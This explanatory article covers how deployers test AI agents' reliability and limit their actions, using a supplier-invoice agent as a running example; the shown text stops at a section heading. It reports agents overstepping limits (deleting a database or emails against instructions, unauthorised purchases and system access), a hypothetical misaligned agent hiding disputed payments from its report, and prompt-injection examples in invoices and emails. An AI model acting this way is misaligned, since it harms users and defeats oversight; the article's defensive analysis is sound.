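# Autonomous AI agents: judging task suitability, limiting actions and requiring approval

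## What delegated agents do and which safety questions are open

An AI agent is a software system built around an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited direct supervision, whereas a chatbot replies to a question and stops. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent filing someone's travel expenses reads the amounts and vendors from photos of the receipts, sorts the costs into categories and submits them through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill, the agent can look for the reason and try again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input.

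People delegate work to an agent to save time, and most of the saving comes from not watching each step. They therefore have to decide beforehand whether the agent is reliable enough for the task, which actions to block, and which to allow only after approval.

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can reach harder goals, work in more complex surroundings, cope better with the unexpected, and operate with less human help. The last of these is partly a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, so two agents with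 identical capabilities may have very different freedom to act without their users.

### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent produces requests, and other software carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives the sequence for the most common arrangement:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the form of input that each one takes.
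2. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request for one concrete operation. It names a tool and fills in the details: the payment tool, say, with a supplier and an amount.
3. The application runs the operation and sends the result back to the model.
4. The model takes the result into account and either makes another tool call or gives its final answer.

Nothing has happened in the outside world between the second step and the third, so the application can still refuse the call or hold it for someone to decide. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the application receives a response. Anyone who wants to control these tools has to do so earlier, when deciding whether to switch them on.

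An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take in a deployment. The number of tools is a poor measure of its size, because one tool that runs arbitrary commands lets the agent do almost anything the computer can do, while a tool that looks up purchase orders allows a single kind of action. The files, websites and accounts the agent can reach also matter, so the same agent can do more damage on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

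### Developer, deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties. The model developer trains the AI model. The deployer builds or runs the agent on top of that model and decides which tools it gets. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One organisation may fill several roles, and several organisations may share a role. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the model developer. OpenAI and the company that makes the app are both deployers because each runs part of the system. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

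The division matters when something goes wrong. The white paper describes a user, not living in Japan, who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases, the user could have not given the agent authority to buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each party could have prevented the harm, each can blame the others. The deployer makes most of the practical choices, since it controls the tools and often knows the task better than the developer.

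### An illustrative case: supplier invoices

Suppose a company's finance department sets up an agent to process supplier invoices. The company's technical staff are the deployer, and an accounts clerk is the user. The agent handles, say, 1,000 invoices a month, each in five steps: it reads the invoice; extracts the supplier, amount and bank details; matches them to a purchase order; pays the invoice; and notifies the supplier.

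At five steps per invoice, the agent takes 5,000 steps a month. The first three steps change nothing outside the company, and a mistake in them does no harm until the agent acts on it. The last two, which move money and send messages, happen 2,000 times a month in total and are hard to undo.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' deployments in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering, while finance, customer service, sales and similar fields each accounted for at most a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

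Those figures cover one provider and rely on classifications by a Claude model. Deployments that make many small calls, as coding agents do, also count for more in the sample. This probably explains part of the low share of irreversible actions, since a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. That low share is a poor guide for the finance department, where two in five of the agent's steps are actions that somebody outside the company will notice.

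### Why an agent takes a harmful action

An agent overreaches when its actions go beyond what the user authorised, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. For example, an invoice agent that finds no matching purchase order might create one to get the invoice through. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic in which an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked it. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

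An agent makes an honest mistake when it takes no extra initiative but is wrong about what its action will affect. For example, it might pay the wrong supplier because two suppliers have nearly the same name. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

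In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, to redirect it from the user's task. An email in the user's inbox might contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An invoice might contain small print with an instruction to send this and all future payments to a new account. An invoice agent is exposed to this danger because its work requires reading documents that outsiders wrote.

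The remaining cause is a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, training might leave an agent with a drive to clear its queue, whatever the finance department wants. The agent might then pay disputed invoices and leave the disputes out of its monthly report. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. The company has since disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, though this does not by itself establish that a model had a goal of its own.

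These causes call for different tests. A trial on a few hundred genuine invoices gives a fair idea of how often the agent makes honest mistakes. It gives almost no information about prompt injection, because genuine invoices contain no attacks, and it might miss misalignment, because a misaligned agent could behave well during the trial. The cause matters much less once an agent has requested a harmful action, because blocking the payment protects the company's money whether the agent was confused or under an attacker's influence.

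### Forbid, approve, or allow and undo

A deployer can respond to a risky action in three ways.

An action limit forbids an action by removing it from the agent's action space, or restricts it by amount, place or time. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to keep agents from controlling weapons at all. Anthropic's coding agent has a rule against sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Its automated check never approves such an action, so a user who wants it must leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally. Forbidding an action also prevents the agent from using it for legitimate purposes.

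The deployer can instead place an approval gate before the action, so that the agent must wait for a person or an automated reviewer to approve it. The white paper's example is a large, irreversible financial transaction. A gate keeps the action available but takes time and attention, and people who answer many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

The deployer can also allow an action and make sure that someone can undo it. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of what the agent has done, and making actions that people review only afterwards easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its coding agent, which edits files inside the user's project without any check because a version history lets the user inspect the changes later. Reversal works only if someone looks in time. The plane ticket to Japan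 was perhaps refundable for a day or so, but the user noticed too late.

All three can operate in the same deployment. The finance department might forbid its agent to change a supplier's stored bank details, require a clerk's approval for payments above some amount, and hold smaller payments until the next morning so that a clerk can cancel them. These are standing rules, which somebody sets in advance for a whole class of actions. Users of some Anthropic products already set such rules when they mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

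### The two practices and their open questions

The white paper proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, and two of them deal with these choices.

Before using an agent, the deployer or user should thoroughly assess whether it can do the task reliably across the conditions it will meet. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how to do this. An agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so failures that are rare at each step can still make overall failure likely, and many real-world events won't occur to testers. They saw few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to the real ones.

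The other practice is to limit what the agent can do and require approval for some actions. Some decisions are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and for these the user should give explicit permission. The agent should be unable to take certain other actions at all. A deployer who cannot establish how reliable an agent is has to rely more on approval and limits. However, Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent without permission for an action might get around the limit by emailing a person and persuading them to do it instead.

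Under each practice the white paper lists questions that it leaves open, and OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on them and on related topics. Most of the questions fit into decisions that a deployer meets roughly in this order:

| Decision | Questions open in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Is the agent reliable enough for the task? | How can deployers and users measure reliability in their own use case, and how much testing is enough? Which failures appear only when a person and the agent work together? Which failures will no test reveal in advance? Which tests should the developer run? How can deployers tell users when the agent is reliable and when it is not? |
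| What must the agent be unable to do? | How must sandboxes, the isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, change in order to contain agents? |
| Do the limits hold? | How can a deployer check that the agent keeps to its limits? How can anyone test a sandbox without risking a real escape? |
| Which actions need approval? | How should the answer depend on the agent's measured reliability and on other factors, and how can a deployer enforce it? Do some acts, such as forming a contract, always need a person's approval? |
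| When should a long task pause for a check? | How long may an agent run before a person has to renew its authority? |
| How can a person's approval catch mistakes? | How much context does the person need? What stops approval from becoming a rubber stamp, and would minimum review times help? How can anyone measure whether the oversight is meaningful? |
| Can an automated reviewer replace the person? | How can a deployer verify that the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes, especially if the two had similar training or the agent is the more capable? Which kinds of human oversight are still useful? |
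| When should permissions change? | How should approval requirements move as evidence about the agent's reliability builds up? |

Three rows depart slightly from the original list. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents "time out" periodically until a person reauthorises them, but don't specify an interval. Their questions about automated reviewers belong to a separate practice, automatic monitoring. The last row extends their question about reliability and approval to the period after deployment.

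The table omits two of their questions. One is about liability: when does a user who employs an agent in unintended ways become responsible for the harm? The other is largely about deliberate abuse: which capabilities open to misuse should developers and deployers have to test for? Neither concerns a setting that a deployer can choose.

A larger gap in the white paper is security against attackers who try to hijack an agent. Shavit and colleagues expected this to become a significant challenge, but they acknowledge that none of their practices covers it. For an agent that opens a thousand documents from outsiders every month, nearly every decision in the table involves this risk.

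## Testing whether an agent is reliable enough for a task

An agent's reliability depends on the task and the conditions, so a deployer cannot determine it by looking up a model's score. A model that reads typed invoices almost perfectly may misread photographs of crumpled ones. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing an agent's subtasks separately as well as testing the whole agent. A natural order is to describe the task, test the agent on each part, test it on the whole task, and then test it with the people who will use it.

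### Describing the task and its conditions

The description covers the agent's inputs, the outputs it must produce and the conditions it must handle. For the finance department, this means the suppliers, languages and currencies it deals with, the share of invoices that arrive as scans, and how the accounting system behaves when overloaded.

A reliability test should also define failure. An invoice agent can get an invoice right, pass it to a clerk or get it wrong. Passing it on takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, whereas a wrong payment may cost the whole amount. Suppose one agent passes on 10% of invoices and gets 0.1% wrong, while another passes on none and gets 2% wrong. Ranking them by success rate alone would favour the second (98% against 89.9%), but most finance departments would prefer the first.

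Users also need the description so they know when to rely on the agent. For example, if the tests covered only typed invoices in English or German, up to €20,000, from suppliers already on file, a clerk who knows this can process a handwritten invoice in Polish without the agent.

### Testing each subtask

An early deployer used GPT-4 to build an agent that troubleshoots problems with Amazon's cloud services. The deployer divided the work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and wrote a separate test for each. Shavit and colleagues offer this as an example to follow, but acknowledge that a complex job may have too many subtasks to test them all. In that case, a deployer could start by testing high-risk actions such as financial transactions. In the invoice case, it would test the payment and the extraction of bank details, which the payment depends on.

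Each subtask test should start from correct inputs, so that a misread amount does not cause a failure in matching invoices to purchase orders. Grading is easy where a right answer exists. A short program can compare the extracted amount with the true one, but a person or an AI has to read an email to a supplier to grade it. Anthropic recommends fixed checks where possible, an AI grader where necessary, and people where the results need further validation.

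Running each step on a wrong input is also useful because it shows how far later steps can correct the mistakes of earlier ones. For example, a tester can give the agent an amount of €12,500 when the purchase order shows €1,250, and check whether it stops.

### How errors compound

Suppose the tests show that the agent gets each of its five steps right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all five right is

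0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 = 0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975

The agent therefore succeeds on 97.5% of invoices, and about 25 of the month's 1,000 go wrong. The same multiplication gives the results for other rates, and for a longer task of 50 steps:

| Success per step | Success over 5 steps | Invoices wrong per 1,000 | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 49 | 60.5% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 25 | 77.8% |
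| 99.9% | 99.5% | 5 | 95.1% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 1 | 99.0% |

Real agents differ from this in several ways, one of which is that they may recover from mistakes. An agent that notices and corrects four out of five of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, which reduces the total to about five invoices. But it has to notice a mistake before it pays, because discovering a wrong transfer afterwards does not bring the money back.

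Errors may also cluster on the same invoice, for example because a bad scan causes trouble at every step. The number of invoices that go wrong can range from five in 1,000, if all five steps fail on the same invoices, to 25 in 1,000, if no invoice has more than one error. So for these error rates, assuming that errors are independent gives an average close to the worst possible.

Clustering across invoices is more dangerous and is hard to see in an average. If the largest supplier sends 200 invoices a month and changes its layout, the agent might misread all 200 in one month. The yearly average could still be about 25 errors a month if the other eleven months had few errors.

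### Testing the whole agent

Subtask tests miss mistakes in the handover between steps, which only a test of the complete task will reveal. For example, the agent may extract both the net and the gross amount correctly, then pay the net amount when it should pay the gross.

A shadow run can test the agent under realistic conditions without risking money. The agent processes real invoices as they arrive, but the deployer's software records each payment and email instead of carrying it out. Clerks handle the same invoices as usual, and someone compares the results. Because the agent's actions are never carried out, a shadow run can't show how it handles responses such as a rejected bank transfer or a supplier's complaint. The deployer therefore also needs a test copy of the accounting system that can produce rejections, delays and error messages on demand.

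### Testing the agent together with its user

Some failures happen only when a person and an agent work together. A clerk may write "pay the Miller invoice" when two suppliers have that name, or answer the agent's question without opening the invoice. If the agent makes no mistakes for a month, the clerk may stop checking its work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot whose design would suit this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked every participant to speed up the same model-training script. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

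The pilot measured speed, but a deployer could measure reliability the same way, by holding the task fixed and scoring what the person and the agent produce together. The finance department could give its clerks the same 100 invoices, ten with planted errors, let a randomly chosen half of the clerks use the agent, and count the wrong payments in each group. With only a handful of clerks, the result would be rough. Clerks may also behave differently once they are used to the agent, so the department should repeat the test after a month or two.

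### Success on average and success every time

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so an agent may process an invoice correctly today and fail on an identical one tomorrow. To measure this, testers run each task several times. They can report the average success rate or the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k attempts.

An agent's average success rate can differ widely from how often it succeeds on every repeated attempt at a task. For example, a consistent agent might always handle the same nine out of ten invoices correctly and fail on the tenth, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every invoice. Both average 90%. Over five attempts at each invoice, the consistent agent succeeds every time on 90% of invoices, but the erratic agent does so on only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The consistent agent is easier to deploy because the department can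 find out which invoices it gets wrong and send those to a clerk, whereas the erratic agent could fail on any invoice.

Developers sometimes report success on *at least one* of k attempts instead. By that measure, the erratic agent scores 99.999% over five attempts and looks far better than the consistent one. This is relevant when a programmer can run the agent five times and keep the version that works, but not when the agent is sending a payment that goes out only once.

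### How reliable recent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to AI agents. It cites agents that looked capable in testing but failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

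The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Twelve measures fall into four groups:

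| Group | What the researchers measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and resource use stay the same | Running each task five times |
| Robustness | How much success drops when tools fail, data formats change or instructions have different wording | Causing faults with a probability of 20%, changing formats, and rewording each task five ways |
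| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Asking the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Having an AI model review the record of each task |

One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Because an agent that fails every run also gets a perfect score, this measure is useful only alongside the ordinary success rate.

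Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Every model had trouble repeating its successes. From run to run, agents tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

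Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. This matters for an agent with several users, since one clerk might write "settle this" and another "pay this invoice". A deployer should test the agent with real requests from its own staff.

A popular safeguard is to let an agent act when it is confident and call a person when it is not. This depends on the agent being less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Recent models' confidence matches their overall success rate better than before, but on GAIA they made no clear progress at telling right cases from wrong ones, and some of the newest got worse. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every invoice and is right on 95% of them is well calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which invoices to check.

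Safety improved most clearly. The latest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. For all models, the most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for an agent that handles invoices.

The overall score has risen slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues constructed it. They average consistency, robustness and predictability but leave out safety, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. That is a good reason, but safety has clearly improved, and the score does not reflect this. The study also uses only 26 τ-bench tasks and one agent setup per benchmark, includes no deliberate attacks, and predates the strongest current models. Its methods are more useful to a deployer than its scores, since anyone can run a task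 five times or reword a request.

### What time horizons leave out

The best-known measure of agents' abilities is METR's time horizon. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds out how long the same tasks take skilled people. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. Both horizons describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone.

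An agent's time horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about half a minute, but this figure is only an illustration, since METR (2026) warns that nobody can fit a 99% horizon without far more and better tasks.

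Horizons have grown quickly since. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

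The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) accepted that introducing a larger set in January 2026 slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

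METR states that a horizon of X hours does not mean that people can delegate tasks shorter than X to an agent, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An agent with a week-long horizon may therefore still be too unreliable to process invoices, even if each one takes a clerk only five minutes. Processing 1,000 invoices is a five-minute task repeated 1,000 times, not one long task, so the important measure is how rarely the agent fails.

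The time a person needs for a short task is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. The type of work matters more. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. An invoice agent that clicks through an old accounting program might do much worse than one that sends structured requests to a modern program.

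A 50% horizon also combines tasks on which an agent performs consistently with tasks on which its results vary. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. A deployer would want to know which group its own task belongs to, but can't learn this from the horizon.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly need no knowledge of a particular workplace. Agents do worse on messier work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable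 Tasks* (2026).

The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures were converted from a general capability index rather than measured directly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, an agent will probably perform worse on a deployer's own work than on a benchmark.

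### How many test runs are enough

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower. A deployer that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

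If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A deployer therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs for a bound of 0.1%, and about 300 for a bound of 1%. METR similarly estimates that measuring 99% time horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths.

For the finance department, 300 invoices without an error are reassuring but still consistent with an upper bound of almost ten wrong invoices a month. To lower that bound to one a month, the department would need an error-free test on three months' worth of invoices. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

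Even a good agent may fail at least once in 300 runs. One that fails on one invoice in 1,000 has a 26% chance of doing so. An agent with the 2.5% failure rate from the compounding example would fail seven or eight times on average, and is almost certain to fail at least once. A test of this size can therefore expose poor agents, but it cannot distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

The arithmetic rests on conditions that a deployer can easily break:

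- **The runs must be independent.** Running 30 invoices ten times each does not amount to 300 independent runs. It gives good information about consistency, but if the agent always succeeds on those 30, the last 270 runs add little about other invoices.
- **The invoices must be new to the agent.** Suppose the deployer fixes each problem and tests again on the same 300 invoices until none fails. The final clean result shows only that the agent can handle those 300. The bound requires a fresh sample.
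- **The answers must be right.** Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. If clerks make a mistake on 1% of invoices, then even a perfect agent will appear to fail on 1%. A second person should examine every case where the agent and the clerk disagree.

### Rare and unforeseen conditions

The bound applies only to invoices like those in the sample. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is in Japanese yen, a currency with no equivalent of cents, and the agent always pays these invoices a hundred times too much. A random sample of 300 invoices has an 86% chance of containing none in yen. The problem would add only 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, so the bound may well remain true even though the department would lose a lot of money about once every two months.

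A deployer can test how an agent handles unusual cases by writing invoices in unusual currencies, with negative amounts, with two suppliers on one page, or with a total that doesn't match the items above it. The deployer needs to tally these results separately, because fifty invented oddities don't show how often the agent will fail in an ordinary month. Any failure among them still identifies something to fix or to route to a clerk.

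This approach covers only the cases that someone thinks of. Shavit and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, whose deployment slowed significantly because it was hard to evaluate their reliability in unanticipated conditions. Some conditions do not exist when the agent is tested, such as a tax rate that a government introduces the following year. Others arise when agents interact, for example when a supplier's agent starts answering the invoice agent's emails.

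An agent's past error rate can't be used to estimate the risk from attacks, because an attacker chooses which invoice to send and can repeat any trick that works. The share of malicious invoices in last month's post therefore does not predict next month's. A deployer needs separate tests with planted instructions, and must assume that real attackers will try things the testers did not.

### Deciding whether to delegate

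No universal pass mark follows from all this, because the tolerable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that processing an invoice by hand takes five minutes, that a clerk's time costs €40 an hour and that the average invoice is for €2,000. Full delegation would then save about €3,300 a month. After 300 clean runs, the department cannot rule out about ten wrong payments, or €20,000. If it could not recover that money, the test would not justify full delegation. After 3,000 clean runs, the figure would be one wrong payment, or €2,000, and delegation would begin to look worthwhile. (A similar comparison for each single action helps to decide which ones need a person's approval.)

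The department should make the same calculation for its clerks, who also make mistakes, because an agent does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. Even at the same error rate, though, agents can be riskier, because ten copies of an agent will probably all misread the same new layout, while ten clerks rarely will.

The choice need not be the same for the whole job:

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Invoice case |
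|---|---|---|
| Delegate fully | The upper bound on failures is tolerable at the real volume, and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse | Reading invoices, extracting details and matching purchase orders |
| Delegate with controls | The agent usually succeeds, but some failures would be costly, and a limit or a person can catch them in time | Paying invoices and notifying suppliers |
| Do not delegate | One failure would be intolerable, realistic tests are impossible, or checking the work takes as long as doing it | Changing a supplier's stored bank details |

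An organisation can fully delegate the first three steps only if it has controls over the last two, because a misread amount could otherwise lead to a wrong payment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to real use. They also argue that the requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

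If an agent tests poorly but fails mostly on certain kinds of cases, the deployer can narrow the task to exclude them. For example, an agent might fail on 3% of all invoices but on none of the 1,000 typed ones in the sample. It could then process the typed invoices and leave the rest to clerks, provided that a fresh sample of typed invoices confirms the pattern. The decision to use the agent applies only to the version tested, so the agent needs retesting if it gets a new model or tool.

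### Official criteria for suitability

Governments have begun to publish frameworks for this decision, but they mostly list what organisations should consider without specifying how reliable an agent must be. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is one of the most detailed. It proposes judging an agent by its capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own, rather than judging its tools one by one, partly because many tools do the same thing.

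The invoice agent has at least four of the listed capabilities: it understands images, manages files and data, carries out business transactions and sends official communications. For each, the organisation considers how the agent might fail, how an outsider might manipulate it and how a tool might malfunction. It then records the possible harm in a risk register and attaches technical controls, some of which are compulsory. An agent with more capabilities needs stricter controls, so one that only reads invoices gets a lighter review than one that also pays them.

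Assessing agents by their capabilities is a practical way to sort hundreds of proposals, and it doesn't require technical training. But capabilities indicate what could go wrong, not how often. The assessment would list the same risks for two invoice agents with identical capabilities even if one failed ten times as often, so the organisation still needs test results to choose between them.

In its 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants organisations to keep checking after deployment that an agent works as expected and that changes in the model or its surroundings have not affected it. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closest to setting a pass mark. It calls for minimum levels of performance as part of an explicit decision on whether to deploy, but leaves each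 organisation to set them. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, bases its safety classes on how critical the setting is, how intelligent the system is and how widely it will operate. The last criterion makes sense given the arithmetic above, because the same failure rate does a hundred times more damage at a hundred times the volume.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets out a process for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which includes registration and the consent of participants. An agent that processes supplier invoices probably does not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

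### Which tests fall to the developer and which to the deployer

The model developer can run a test once on behalf of thousands of deployers, which is a reason to give it the checks that every deployment needs. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a model's tendency to act in line with its user's goals. The developer also knows most about how it trained the model and can correct a problem at the source.

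But the model's developer does not know which tools an agent will have or what documents it will read. Rabanser and colleagues caution that the same model could have a quite different reliability profile in another agent setup. Published scores are also likely to overstate how well the model will perform in practice. METR notes that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, which makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating real-world performance. The deployer's own invoices are a better test partly because nobody has trained the model to do well on them.

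So the deployer has to test the complete agent on the intended task, but the user shares some of the responsibility. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. If a doctor uses it in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor. If it is a consumer app, more may fall on the company that offers it, because an ordinary patient cannot judge the result. By the same reasoning, an accounts clerk should notice an absurd amount but cannot measure a failure rate of 1%, so the technical staff have to do the statistical testing.

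Smaller deployers may not be able to run 3,000 trials. They could buy a finished agent from a company that has tested it on many customers' invoices, or pay an independent evaluator. They would still need to check that their own invoices resemble those in the tests, and a few hundred shadow runs would reveal a large difference.

Tests for misuse are divided in a similar way. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models check whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or produce propaganda tailored to individuals. These dangers come largely from the model, so every product built on it shares them. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that it may be important to require deployers to assess what harm their own systems could enable, or to have the developer do it for them.

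There is a good argument for having the deployer do at least some of the testing for misuse, because the agent's tools determine what a dishonest user can do with it. A model that is harmless in conversation can be used for fraud once it can make payments. A finance department using such an agent should test whether an employee could get it to pay an invented supplier, or to split one large invoice into several that each fall below the approval limit. The model's developer could not design the invoice-splitting test because it doesn't know the department's limit.

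## Limiting what an agent can do

Passing a test does not rule out harmful requests, so a deployer also needs to limit what the agent can do. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means granting only the access that the task needs. This is an old rule in computer security, but it is harder to apply to agents because they choose their steps as they go, and nobody knows in advance exactly what access they will need.

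### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who according to Fortune (2026) directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway.

In posts that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. Screenshots show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

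Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. If its access had been read-only, losing the instruction would have done no harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the incident to make the same distinction between an instruction in ordinary language and a boundary that software enforces.

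Other users have reported similar failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of the conversation in 28, with some reports in both groups. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that had dropped out of the conversation.

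Instructions are still worth writing. They take almost no effort, and they can express wishes that are hard to turn into rules, such as being patient with a confused supplier. But a deployer shouldn't rely on them to prevent anything serious.

### Withheld tools and credentials

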